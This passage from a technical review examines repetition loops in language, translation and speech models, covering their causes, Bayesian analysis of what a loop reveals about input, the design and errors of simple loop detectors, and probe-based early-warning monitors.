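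All 32 alarms were correct about bad output, but they would all have been wrong about unfamiliar input, because every test sentence came from the same collection as the training data. Any alarm in this test would have been wrong about the input, so the experiment shows that familiar text can cause repetition, but not what share of the loops in mixed traffic come from familiar text.

The researchers took up to 250 of the worst translations from each detector, and only 32 came from this rule, so those were probably all it flagged among the 1.3 million, or about one in 40,000. The 86 repetitive hallucinations among 3,415 translations don't give a comparable rate, because the detectors had picked that sample.

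Another test suggests that the model had often learned enough to translate the sentences correctly. Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 translations in which the model had shown low confidence. They generated ten alternatives for each, randomly switching off parts of the network every time, and kept the one that a separate quality model scored highest. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and hallucinations became about a third as common. The researchers attribute most hallucinations to "bad luck" during generation. However, the 200 translations included every kind of error, so the result is less certain for repetition alone.

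### Loops in a bank's software

The translation model was tiny by current standards. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes loops in a more recent working system, at the Chinese company Sunline. The system uses a language model to document the program code behind financial transactions, in batches of 20 transactions. Processing normally takes about 28 minutes, but in 75% to 80% of runs it took much longer, up to 160 minutes. The logs showed that the delays came from outputs that repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

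That figure is a share of runs, and each run contains many outputs. Suppose, for illustration, that a run makes 400 requests to the model, each with the same independent chance of looping. A chance of only 0.37% per request would then be enough to disrupt about 77% of runs.

Wang and colleagues found three kinds of loop:

- When the model listed the business rules for unfreezing an account, it began correctly and then went round in a circle. Rules 17 to 22 repeated rules 11 to 16 under new numbers, and rule 23 started the circle again. This is a soft loop.
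- When it listed the methods that a piece of code calls, it wrote the name of one data-copying method over and over, although the correct answer contained that name once.
- When it described a flowchart in PlantUML, a language for writing diagrams as text, it ended with line after line of "endif".

The flowchart shows how an ordinary task can lead to a loop. It had six conditions, and PlantUML requires a separate "endif" to close each one, so a correct version repeats that line six times. Xu and colleagues found that most tokens in a sentence become more probable after the sentence has appeared just once. By the time the model has closed all six conditions, self-reinforcement may be strong enough to produce a seventh "endif".

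It is hard to say whether the bank's code was unfamiliar. It is private, so the original model had probably never seen it, but it is written in Java, one of the most widely used programming languages. Sunline had also fine-tuned the model, perhaps on similar code. Wang and colleagues did not measure familiarity. They blame greedy decoding, which the company used so that the same input would always give the same output.

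Their remedies support that explanation. Beam search with five partial texts removed the loops when the program stopped as soon as it had five complete texts. Without that early stop, the repetition rate was still 60%. A presence penalty of 1.2 fixed only the circling business rules. Preference training, with looping outputs as the examples to avoid, reduced all three kinds of loop. In Holtzman and colleagues' tests of open-ended writing, however, beam search left 29% of GPT-2's outputs repetitive.

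The same code could thus lead to a loop under some decoding settings and not others. The code may still have played a part, because more familiar code might not have caused loops even under greedy decoding. To find out, someone would have to run public and private code of similar length and difficulty through the same system with the same settings.

### Temperatures below the recommended range

Other operators want predictable output for similar reasons. Ginart and colleagues mention that it makes debugging easier and that some deployments require it. The obvious way to get it is to set the temperature to zero, but the usual advice for open reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 and Qwen's QwQ is at least 0.5 to 0.7, because they loop at lower settings.

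Pipis and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 49% of its answers to AIME problems at temperature 0. Duan and colleagues tested the same model at 0.6 and found loops on only two of 30 AIME problems. The two studies defined loops differently and used somewhat different exams, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the problems are similar enough that a difference in familiarity is unlikely to explain such a large gap. An operator who sees many loops from a reasoning model should check the temperature before examining the inputs.

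The recommended settings don't always prevent loops either. Ginart and colleagues report that even leading models, running at higher temperatures, sometimes loop in products such as the code editor Cursor.

### Gemini's 86 repetitions

One such case became widely known in the summer of 2025. According to PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'*, a user left Google's Gemini model alone in Cursor to repair a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The repairs kept failing, and the model's comments grew more despairing. After more than 20 further attempts, it wrote that it was a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species, the planet, the universe and a series of still larger categories. It then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

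Here the model first used one sentence pattern with changing endings, then dropped the endings. Duan and colleagues saw a similar order in reasoning models, which began to repeat their content before their wording.

Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* (2025) reports that Logan Kilpatrick, Google's product lead for AI Studio, called it an "annoying infinite looping bug" and said the company was working on a fix, but he gave no cause. The compiler was new code, so part of the input was certainly new to the model. But programmers often ask models to fix bugs, and by the end the context also contained a long record of failed attempts and self-reproach. PC Gamer speculates that the model had learned this tone from programmers complaining online. If so, the loop developed from a very familiar kind of text.

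Cases like this reach the news because they are striking. Other users reported similar behaviour, but their reports don't show how often Gemini looped or how many of its loops began with a difficult bug.

### Faults in the serving software

A company can also cause loops by changing the software that runs a model. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to give nonsensical answers. OpenAI (2024) traces them to an update meant to improve the service. With certain arrangements of graphics chips, the programs that carry out the model's calculations produced wrong results, so the system chose slightly wrong tokens and the words made no sense together.

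OpenAI's account mentions only incoherent text, but some users also saw repetition. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Went Berserk, Giving Nonsensical Responses All Night* describes answers in which one phrase filled the screen. In an example from Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024), ChatGPT recommended a jazz album and then wrote "Happy listening" more than a dozen times. A request that leads to a jazz recommendation is a familiar kind of input.

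Given the timing, the fault is the most likely cause of these loops. Wrong tokens can start a loop, as Nougat's mistakes did. But OpenAI doesn't mention the repetition, and a service with so many users probably produces some loops every day.

The faults that affected Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025 apparently did not cause loops. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three of them:

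| Fault | Effect |
|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer contexts | Worse answers, with up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests affected at the peak |
| An error gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and invalid code |
| A compiler error sometimes removed the most probable token from the candidates | Poor choices of token |

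The third fault might even have interrupted loops. In an established loop, the most probable token is usually the one that continues it, so removing that token forces the model to write something else. The fault could also have made an answer run on by removing the end-of-sequence token. The postmortem reports neither effect. A monitor that looked only for repetition would probably have missed all three faults.

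A later fault did make Claude repeat itself. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug in the company's coding agent, which keeps its earlier reasoning in the session history. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. Because of the bug, the program kept deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session, so the agent worked with less and less record of why it had taken its earlier steps. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

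This fits the finding in *DeLoop* that agents repeat a call far more often when the record of it is missing. However, the *DeLoop* agents lost the call and its result, whereas Claude Code lost its reasoning. Anthropic doesn't say whether any session repeated itself endlessly, so users may have seen repeated steps rather than full loops.

These models arguably did receive unfamiliar input, since a history without its reasoning is probably rare in the training data, and so is a half-garbled answer that the model has to continue. A loop could still be a sign of unfamiliar text in this broad sense. But the software created that text, so an operator would not have found the cause by searching the users' requests for something unusual.

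Running a fixed set of ordinary prompts before and after every change can also miss such faults. A short test prompt would not have revealed a bug that appeared only after an hour without activity. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the users' complaints at first, and the company needed more than a week to find the cause of the repetition. Useful tests therefore have to include long and interrupted sessions and run on every type of hardware in use.

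These accounts from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic establish possible causes of looping, but none gives a loop rate, so they don't show how common each cause is. Another cause is input designed to make a model loop, which need not be unfamiliar to the model.

### From a looping page to an unfamiliar page

If the loop rates for familiar and unfamiliar inputs are known, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a loop began with an unfamiliar input. Let $\pi$ be the share of all inputs that are unfamiliar, $u$ the share of unfamiliar inputs that lead to loops, and $f$ the share of familiar inputs that do. Then

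$$P(\text{unfamiliar} \mid \text{loop}) = \frac{\pi u}{\pi u + (1-\pi) f}$$

The numerator counts loops on unfamiliar inputs, and the denominator counts all loops. The rule is often easier to use with odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{unfamiliar} \mid \text{loop})}{P(\text{familiar} \mid \text{loop})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{u}{f}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds that an input is unfamiliar, before anyone sees a loop. The second, $u/f$, is how much a loop changes those odds. If $u/f$ equals 1, the odds stay the same, so a loop is not evidence about whether the input was unfamiliar.

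Sun and colleagues tested how often the document reader Nougat loops. It looped on 4.4% of their general sample of arXiv papers, which we can treat as familiar, and on 13.2% of the quantum physics papers, which we can treat as unfamiliar, along with those on marketing. At these rates, if 1,000 of 10,000 pages are about quantum physics and the rest are like the general sample, Nougat will loop on 132 of the quantum physics pages and 396 of the others. Unfamiliar pages then make up 25% of the 528 that loop.

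The table gives the same calculation for other cases. Each entry is the share of looping pages that are unfamiliar.

| Rates used | 1% of pages unfamiliar | 10% unfamiliar | 50% unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, $u$ = 8.1%, $f$ = 4.4% | 2% | 17% | 65% |
| Quantum physics, $u$ = 13.2%, $f$ = 4.4% | 3% | 25% | 75% |
| Quantum physics, $u$ = 13.2%, $f$ = 1.5% | 8% | 49% | 90% |
| Every unfamiliar page loops, $u$ = 100%, $f$ = 4.4% | 19% | 72% | 96% |

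A loop is poor evidence that a page is unfamiliar when unfamiliar pages are rare. In every column of the second row, a loop triples the odds that the page is unfamiliar. If those odds start at 1 to 99, about 97 in 100 looping pages are still familiar.

The last row is close to the best case for a loop alarm. It assumes Nougat loops on every unfamiliar page, as it may on pages in non-Latin scripts. Even so, if only 1% of pages are unfamiliar, fewer than one in five of the pages it loops on are unfamiliar.

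The third row uses the 1.5% loop rate that Meta measured on arXiv pages. Combining rates from two different tests isn't a fair measurement, but it shows how much the answer depends on $f$. With 10% of pages unfamiliar, the share rises from 25% to 49% without any change in how Nougat handles quantum physics.

These results already combine the two steps of the inference. Sun and colleagues counted the pages on which Nougat's own detector reported a loop, so the rates include its false alarms and leave out the loops it missed. Multiplying them by the detector's precision would count its errors twice.

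Making loops rarer doesn't necessarily make each one more informative. For quantum physics, the ratio $u/f$ is 2.2 with LOCR, Sun and colleagues' own model, and 3 with Nougat. For marketing, it is 3 with LOCR and 1.8 with Nougat. An operator who switched from Nougat to LOCR would see far fewer loops, but each would be about as weak a sign of unfamiliar input as before.

Speech recognition models can loop less often on clips without a voice than on clips with speech. In Zolkepli's tests, Whisper large-v3 looped on 0.8% of clips without a voice and 0.9% of clips with speech. At these rates, if 10% of all clips had no voice, about 9% of the looping clips would have none.

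The translation experiment suggests a case where the inference could work. If familiar sentences set off the repeated-phrase rule only once in 40,000 translations, $f$ is tiny, and $u$ needn't be large for the inference to work. With 1% of sentences unfamiliar, half of all alarms would come from unfamiliar sentences if just one in 400 of them set off the rule. Guerreiro and colleagues tested no unfamiliar text, so we don't know whether the real rate is that high.

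But because loops on familiar input are so rare, a small software fault could produce most of the alarms. Suppose a service with these rates translates a million sentences a day. The rule would flag about 25 unfamiliar sentences and 24 familiar ones. If a faulty update made 0.1% of all translations loop on one day, it would add about 1,000 alarms, and unfamiliar text would cause only about 2% of that day's total.

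## What do simple loop detectors catch, miss and flag by mistake?

The alarms in the calculations for Nougat and the translation model come from simple rules that compare a number with a fixed limit. These rules need no training, so each one reflects its designer's idea of what a loop looks like. A rule misses loops that don't fit that idea and wrongly flags healthy text that does.

### Whisper's compression check

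The transcription code that OpenAI released with Whisper includes a loop check. The code splits a recording into 30-second windows and compresses each window's transcript with zlib. It then calculates the compression ratio, which is the number of characters divided by the number of compressed bytes. A transcript fails if its ratio is above 2.4, as Deepgram's *Exploring OpenAI Whisper Speech Recognition* explains. The sample transcript on the *Create transcription* page of OpenAI's developer documentation has a ratio of 1.24.

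By this measure, a transcript that contains only the word "no" nine times scores about 2.3, and one with ten scores about 2.6, so the check would reject a correct transcript of someone who says "no" ten times. It can also miss a loop, because the ratio covers the whole window. If 300 characters of ordinary speech compress to 200 bytes, and a loop then adds 200 characters but only 20 bytes, the ratio is 500/220, or about 2.3, and the transcript passes.

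When a transcript fails, the program tries again at a higher temperature, going from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 until a transcript passes or the attempt at 1 fails. It also tries again if the average log-probability of the tokens is too low, but that test is little use against loops because a model gives looping text a high probability.

The GDELT Project's *Experiments with Whisper ASR* quotes a warning from Whisper's creators that the higher temperatures make a loop less likely but also make the transcript less likely to be correct. The check can therefore replace an obvious failure with fluent but wrong text, without alerting the user. An operator can still find signs of this in OpenAI's interface, which reports the temperature and compression ratio of every segment. A temperature above the starting value means that an earlier attempt failed.

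The GDELT Project, which analyses news coverage, switched off the retries because they made the output vary from run to run. The variation stopped, but repeated text replaced more than half the broadcast. This was a single broadcast, so it doesn't show how often loops occur. One loop may also have led to others, because Whisper normally uses the text of one window as context for the next. Cloudflare hosts a version of the model, and its documentation, *whisper large v3 turbo*, says that turning this off may help prevent loops.

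A small change to the code can weaken the check. OpenAI's *Avoid computing higher temperatures on no_speech segments* made the program skip the retries for any window that the model classified as silent. The program therefore stopped retrying looping transcripts of those windows, even though a later step could reclassify the windows as not silent. OpenAI's *Bugfix* corrected this by limiting the exception to transcripts that had failed the log-probability test.

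The check can also be missing, because it is part of OpenAI's code, not the model. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, has no setting for the compression limit, the log-probability limit or the silence threshold. Cloudflare keeps the check, with the usual limit of 2.4, so the same model can be checked for loops on one service but not on another. Operators who use vLLM can compute the compression ratio from the finished transcript, but they have to write the code for retries themselves.

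### Nougat's token scores

Blecher and colleagues found that searching for exact repeats was not enough to detect loops in the output of Nougat, their document reader. Nougat sometimes alternated between two sentences and changed a few words each time. In reference lists, it sometimes numbered its repetitions. Their rule therefore ignores the text and uses $\ell_x$, the highest raw score that the model gives to any token at position $x$.

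In a loop, the same scores keep coming back, so they vary by a constant amount. The rule looks for this constancy in two steps:

$$v(x) = \operatorname{Var}(\ell_x, \ldots, \ell_{x+14}), \qquad s(x) = \operatorname{Var}\bigl(v(x), v(x+1), \ldots\bigr)$$

The first step measures how much the scores vary within a window of 15 tokens. The second measures how much those window values vary from position $x$ to the end of the page. If $s$ falls below 6.75 and stays there, the detector flags the page as looping.

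In a loop of three tokens with scores of 20, 14 and 18, every window of 15 tokens contains five full cycles, so $v$ is 6.2 everywhere and $s$ is 0. In healthy text, the scores vary more in some places than in others, so $v$ changes and $s$ is larger. The program also applies the rule during generation, using only the last 200 tokens and half the threshold, to stop a loop before it reaches the limit of 4,096 tokens.

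The threshold of 6.75 suits Nougat but would need adjusting for another model. If a second model's scores were twice as spread out, $v$ would be four times as large and $s$ sixteen times as large. The rule also needs the raw scores, which many commercial services don't provide. A long column of zeros might also trigger the rule, since the scores for a regular table are probably regular too.

Blecher and colleagues give no detection rate or false-alarm rate for the rule, so nobody can correct for its errors in the loop rates that Sun and colleagues measured with it.

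### LoopGuard's combined test

LoopGuard, the program by Xu and colleagues that deletes repeated text from a model's cache, combines several weak signs. It examines the last 256 tokens and gives one vote for each of these:

- The type-token ratio is below 0.2, which means at most 51 different tokens.
- The compressed text is less than 12% of its original size. In Whisper's version of the ratio, that is a value above 8.3.
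- The model has given its top choice a probability above 0.9 for at least six tokens in a row.

Two votes produce a warning, but LoopGuard acts only if the repetition also persists, which means that either the window contains almost nothing new for four steps in a row or the end of the text matches what came shortly before it. LoopGuard never acts during the first 64 tokens, and it waits 32 tokens after each intervention.

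Xu and colleagues compared the full test with a version that used only the model's confidence. The confidence-only version left 35.4% of outputs looping, compared with 1.3% for the full test, and 21.2% of its interventions came early in the text, compared with 1.7%. They explain that a model can also be confident for harmless reasons, such as predictable formatting.

An early intervention isn't necessarily a false alarm, though, and the prompts in this comparison were all written to provoke loops. A separate test of whether LoopGuard harms healthy output used questions that require combining facts from several documents, and LoopGuard scored slightly higher than the full cache. Answers to such questions are usually a few words long, so most would have ended before the 64-token waiting period was over. The false-alarm rate on long healthy outputs remains unknown.

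The window's size limits what the test can catch. If a model repeats a 100-token paragraph containing 65 distinct tokens, the window holds about two and a half copies. The type-token ratio is then 0.25, and the text compresses to roughly a fifth of its original size. Both values are above their limits, so only the model's confidence can produce a vote. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that LoopGuard may miss text that repeats its meaning in new words.

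### Repeated actions in coding agents

Coding agents need rules for repeated tool calls as well as repeated text. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, counts consecutive calls to the same tool with the same arguments. According to comments in koda_core's *loop_guard.rs*, part of another agent with a similar design, the rule takes effect after five such calls. The program first advises the model to reconsider, and stops the run only if it detects a loop again.

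Google's (2025) code for this service also looks for repeated sentences. It tracks whether the output is inside a code block, where repeated lines are normal. In long tasks, a language model also checks periodically whether the agent is stuck.

Crush, another coding agent, flags a loop if the same call appears more than five times in the last ten steps (*loop_detection.go*). This catches an agent that occasionally does something else between repeats. But both rules miss an agent that alternates between two calls, such as running a failing test and reopening the same file, because it never makes the same call twice in a row and each call makes up exactly five of the last ten steps.

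Gemini CLI's rule compares calls but not their results, so it could mistake waiting for a loop. For example, an agent might have good reason to make five identical calls to check whether a long computation has finished. In *Long-running shell commands incorrectly trigger loop detection*, LyalinDotCom reports a false alarm from a different kind of waiting, where a single slow search through a large folder triggered Gemini CLI's warning about a potential loop.

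In the forum thread *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes*, a user of the code editor Cursor also describes runs that ended with an error about looping. Someone replied that loop detection can go off incorrectly during long tasks with many changes. Such reports show that false alarms happen but not how common they are, because people rarely write in about a correct alarm or an hour-long session without any alarm.

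OpenClaw, an agent program, responds more gradually. It first warns, then suppresses the repeated call, and blocks the next round of tool use only when the repetition becomes severe. It also has a guard for the period after it condenses the agent's history. In *DeLoop*, Chen and colleagues found that their agents looped about twice as often when the program running them summarised older steps, which supports having this guard.

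### A blinded audit of two detectors

The blinded audit by Lazaridis and colleagues, whose counts served earlier to illustrate detection and false-alarm rates, also reveals what causes a detector's errors. Their detector reports a loop in either of two cases:

1. The output ends with the same stretch of 5 to 40 tokens at least three times in a row.
2. At least four consecutive lines are identical once the program has removed list numbers, capital letters and extra spaces.

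The second rule catches soft loops such as "48. Volans 49. Volans". The researchers also ran the same 81 outputs through Liquid AI's Antidoom detector, which looks for a repeated passage.

| Detector | Loops caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazaridis and colleagues | 36 of 44 (82%) | 5 of 37 (14%) | 88% |
| Antidoom | 26 of 44 (59%) | 1 of 37 (3%) | 96% |

Four of the five false alarms came from outputs with lines made up only of formatting. The program removed the list markers, which left these lines empty, and the detector then treated the empty lines as identical answers. Ignoring empty lines would probably fix this. The fifth false alarm came from a long row of separator characters, which also caused Antidoom's only false alarm. The reviewers considered that output defective, but not a repetition loop.

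The eight loops that the first detector missed had long repeated blocks. Some blocks were longer than 40 tokens, and others changed slightly with each repetition. Antidoom missed six loops of this kind and 12 lists that had collapsed onto one answer. Excluding those 12 lists, it caught 26 of 32 loops, or 81%.

Its detection rate therefore depends heavily on how many such lists the sample contains. Lazaridis and colleagues chose the sample partly based on their own detector's results, and nearly all the prompts asked for lists, so both detectors' rates may be quite different in ordinary traffic.

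On the larger set of Qwen outputs, by contrast, Antidoom raised more than twice as many alarms as the other detector. Nobody labelled those outputs by hand, so it isn't clear which detector was more accurate. The researchers attribute the difference to the two rules detecting different forms of repetition.

Antidoom's lower false-alarm rate matters most when loops are rare. If 1% of outputs loop, the rates in the table imply that about 18% of the outputs Antidoom flags are real loops, compared with 6% for the other detector. But this advantage is uncertain, because Antidoom's one false alarm among 37 healthy outputs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 14%.

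People also sometimes disagreed on what counts as a loop. The first two judgements differed on 12 of the 81 outputs, and a third settled them. As a separate check, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the same texts, and its labels matched the final human verdict on 75. Measured against GPT-5.6 Sol's labels, the detector of Lazaridis and colleagues made seven errors instead of 13. So part of a detector's measured error comes from uncertainty about what counts as a loop, especially when long blocks recur with small changes.

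### Repetition that belongs in the output

The audit's list prompts rarely called for repetition. In everyday use, legitimate repetition is likely to be the main source of false alarms, because the rules are designed to flag repetition. For example, Sunline's flowchart needs six "endif" lines. If they follow one another, a rule that looks for four identical lines will flag the flowchart even though it is correct. The same detector's other rule would flag the decimal expansion of 1/7 if each digit is a token.

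*[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection* describes a false positive that one user ran into in Cursor. The model was writing an internet address as 128 binary digits, and the editor cut it off in the middle of a long run of zeros. With the standard prefix for this type of address, 64 zeros in a row are correct. The reply on Cursor's forum agrees that the detector mistook a valid pattern for a loop.

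Google's coding program Antigravity sends the model an error message when its output looks like a loop. The message, which appears in *Antigravity is down again*, a post on Google's developer forum, gives the model the option of adding a tag if the repetition was intentional. The tag could keep a correct binary address from being treated as a loop, but a model that is stuck might add it too.

Zolkepli built a test for legitimate repetition in speech. In each of its 1,440 clips, someone repeats a word or phrase a known number of times. The number of repeats in the transcript divided by the number in the recording is 1 for a correct transcript and more than 1 for a runaway loop. The table shows the 95th percentile of this ratio, which only 5% of clips exceed.

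| Model | Repeats written per repeat spoken, 95th percentile |
|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.0 |
| Whisper turbo | 18.3 |
| Two versions fine-tuned on Malay | 55.0 and 73.3 |

Suppose large-v3 and turbo each write a word 18 times, but the speaker said it 18 times in large-v3's clip and only once in turbo's. The transcripts are identical, so a rule that uses only the transcript must flag both or neither. To tell them apart, a rule needs information from the recording, just as the translation rule of Guerreiro and colleagues used the German source. Even the length of the clip helps, since nobody can say 200 words in two seconds.

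A model can also fail this test by writing nothing. One of the Malay versions, Malaysian-turbo-v3, was trained on recordings without speech to output nothing when nobody is talking. It wrote words for only 9.3% of voice-free sounds, compared with 89.9% for large-v3, but it also left the transcript empty for 58.0% of the clips with repeated speech. Zolkepli concludes that it had learned to write less in general rather than to recognise silence. A loop detector would pass all of these empty transcripts, so an operator who judged models by their loop alarms would mistake the lost speech for an improvement.

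This side effect seems avoidable. Zolkepli fine-tuned large-v3 in 66 ways, each time including clips of repeated speech with exact transcripts. None of the resulting models deleted more than 0.6% of the repeated speech in the test.

Having no loop detector would also cause problems. Zolkepli counts any token that occurs at least six times in a row as a loop, a rule that would also flag an accurate transcript of someone saying "no no no no no no". The rule flagged about 1% of Malaysian-turbo-v3's transcripts of real Malaysian speech. Excluding them reduced the model's word error rate from 60.7% to 33.9%, because a single looping transcript can add hundreds of wrong words.

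### Collapse that n-gram counts miss

A model can also break down without repeating any exact phrase. In *ECHO*, Li and colleagues studied preference training, which takes probability away from the tokens that the original model favoured. They measured how much of this freed probability went to a single token, and compared that with how many sampled outputs the usual repetition measures counted as degenerate.

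| Model after training | Freed probability that went to one token | Outputs counted as degenerate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 89% | 96% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 90% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 94% | 8% |

The four models look equally damaged in the first column, but repetition measures would often flag only one of them. Li and colleagues describe several ways in which a collapse can escape such measures. It may begin only after the model has finished its visible answer, so a test with a short length limit would miss it. The output may also keep changing form, for example when the model extends a piece of code indefinitely.

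However, the researchers calculated the first column on answers that training had taught the model to reject. A model may behave better when it writes its own answers, so these figures do not prove that users would see bad text.

Gemma 2 9B provides more direct evidence because its outputs were visibly broken. Forms of the word "crash" dominated 11 of the 12 saved outputs, yet the usual measures flagged none of the model's outputs as degenerate. A text that switches between "crash", "crashes", "crashed" and "crashing" may contain few repeated n-grams. Li and colleagues added a measure that exposes this repetition by reducing each word to its stem before counting.

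Checking stems doesn't help when the text has no repetition. The researchers trained a Llama 3 8B model with SimPO for three times their usual number of steps. The repetition measures again flagged no degenerate outputs, but two separate models that score answers rated the trained model's outputs above the starting model's on only about a third of prompts, down from almost two-thirds after the shorter training.

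The decline showed in the starting model's perplexity on the outputs, which was about 4 after the shorter training and 47 after the longer one. Perplexity alone would be a poor replacement for a loop detector, though, because looping text has very low perplexity. A monitor would have to look for both unusually low and unusually high values.

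## Can a monitor warn of a loop before it starts?

Compression ratios and n-gram counts stay normal until a model has repeated some text, so detectors based on them can react only after a loop has begun. An earlier warning would let an operator stop the model, or make it try again, before it produced any of the loop.

Researchers have looked for early signs of a loop in models' internal activity. Two probes could detect loops from this activity, but both learned from examples in which the repetition had already started, so their accuracy doesn't show that they could warn of a loop before it starts. Xie and colleagues trained their probe on activity at blank lines, and it classified passages from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with 90% to 94% accuracy under greedy decoding and 78% to 94% at a temperature of 0.6. Duan and colleagues' probe separated looping from normal text in two models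 with more than 99% accuracy.

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) tested whether a monitor can warn of a loop in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*. Their evaluation method, PREWARN, gives a monitor separate scores for classifying a finished response, detecting a loop under way and raising an alarm before the loop starts.

### Finding the onset in 1,024 responses

The researchers sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and the Swiss model Apertus 8B. The prompts covered mathematics, programming, medical reasoning and following instructions. The models used nucleus sampling at 0.9 and a temperature of 0.7, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The researchers did not try to provoke loops.

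A response counted as a loop only if it ran to the limit. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 read those responses and quoted the text where the repetition began. Its instructions distinguished loops from useful repetition, such as a search that tests 41, then 42, then 43. Repetition was useful if deleting every entry but the first would lose information needed for the task.

People then checked all 1,024 test responses that had reached the limit and received a verdict. They confirmed 97% to 99% of the loops, depending on the model. Most of the verdicts they overturned were on lists or searches that were still making progress. They moved the onset more often, in 26% of the confirmed Apertus loops. In ten of these, Claude had placed the onset 380 to 1,250 tokens too late, so an alarm raised between the true onset and Claude's would have counted as an early warning. Only one person read each response,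 so the study didn't measure how often two people would agree on an onset.

The probes are simple. At each token $t$, a probe computes

$$s_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b)$$

where $h_t$ is the model's normalised internal activity at one layer, $w$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the probes to give high scores from 256 tokens before the onset onwards. A "frozen" probe uses the model's activity as it is and costs almost nothing to run. An "adapted" probe comes with small trained changes to the layers below it. Because the model that writes the text must stay unchanged, an adapted probe needs a second pass through those layers.

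The researchers then chose each probe's alarm threshold using separate validation responses. They took the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of healthy responses raised an alarm, and kept it for the test. A single token above the threshold was enough to raise an alarm.

### Why a length rule looks almost perfect

The usual measure for such monitors is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failing response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

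$$\text{AUROC} = P(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S^+ = S^-)$$

where $S^+$ is the failing response's score and $S^-$ the healthy one's. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When a monitor scores every token, the response's score is its highest token score.

De Negri and colleagues included a rule that uses only length. It scores the last token of any response that reaches 4,096 tokens as 1, and every other token as 0. Every loop reaches the limit and so scores 1. On the Apertus test set, about 0.2% of healthy responses also reach it, which gives an AUROC of 0.998 + 0.002/2, or 0.999, compared with 0.9994 for the frozen probe. But the length rule cannot warn of a loop, because it flags a response only at its last token, typically 3,276 tokens after the loop starts.

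Even random numbers scored 0.89 on Apertus, because a longer response has more chances to produce a high score. If every token gets a random score, the highest score in a 4,096-token response beats the highest in a healthy 500-token response with probability 4,096/4,596, which is also 0.89. Accuracy is no more useful, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would be correct on about 97% of the Apertus responses.

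Another test shows that AUROC does not depend on timing. The researchers shuffled the token scores from three probes within each response. This did not change the value of the highest score, so the AUROC stayed the same, but it moved many high scores to the start. At a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the share of flagged loops with an alarm before the onset rose from 24–43% to about 95%. When they kept only the highest score in each response, the share dropped to 1% or 2%. A real monitor could not shuffle its scores this way, because it would need scores from text that the model had not yet written.

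### Warnings in three models

These results are for the human-checked test set at the 5% setting. The early-warning figures are shares of the loops that raised an alarm at all.

| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that loop | 3.2% | 7.8% | 8.6% |
| Early warning, frozen probe | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Early warning, best untrained rule | 30% | 36% | 20% |
| Early warning, random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
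| Median first alarm of the frozen probe | 172 tokens before the onset | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |

The frozen probes raised an alarm on at least 99% of the loops, so their figures cover nearly all loops. Random alarms caught only about a third, but they are the right comparison for timing because they can fall anywhere in a response. If a quarter of a looping response comes before the loop, about a quarter of random alarms will look like warnings.

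None of the untrained rules did much better than that. Some count repeated tokens or n-grams, which become common only once the model has finished its first cycle. Others raise an alarm when the model becomes very confident, but confidence rises mainly when the model starts to repeat. These rules gave early warning of only 5% to 13% of the loops they flagged. High confidence can also be a sign of good progress, as *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) points out.

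In Apertus and Llama, the frozen probes seem to detect some sign of the approaching loop. The Apertus probe flagged 19% of the last 256 tokens before the onset and 6% of earlier tokens. For Llama, the shares were 9% and 3%. The Mistral probe showed no such rise, flagging 3% of the last 256 tokens and 5% of earlier ones. De Negri and colleagues suggest that the signal in Mistral may be weak, or absent until the loop begins.

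Adapting the layers below the probe more than doubled the share of tokens flagged just before a loop began. It also added many flags far earlier in the response, often in responses that already had an alarm. The best adapted probes gave early warning of 72% of the flagged loops in Apertus, 66% in Llama and 39% in Mistral. For Apertus and Llama, that is a small gain, given that it requires a second pass.

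Timing also depends heavily on the threshold. At the 1% setting, the frozen probes still detected 89% to 98% of loops, but their early-warning rates fell to 43%, 18% and 8%. At the 10% setting, the early-warning rates rose to 75%, 72% and 38%. Requiring 16 or 64 flagged tokens in a row, with the threshold lowered to match, did not make the alarms come earlier.

### Prompts the probes had not seen

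The researchers kept two sources of prompts, programming-contest problems and medical reasoning, out of the probes' training and calibration, though the models themselves may have been trained on them. The models looped less often on these prompts than on the others, at rates of 0.2% for Apertus and 1.1% for Llama and Mistral.

False alarms did not increase. The frozen probes raised them on about 0.3% of healthy responses, far below the 5% allowed. The probes still detected at least 96% of the loops, but later than before. The early-warning rate fell to 46% for Apertus, 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral, where random alarms would have scored 20%. In all three models, the median first alarm came after the loop had started.

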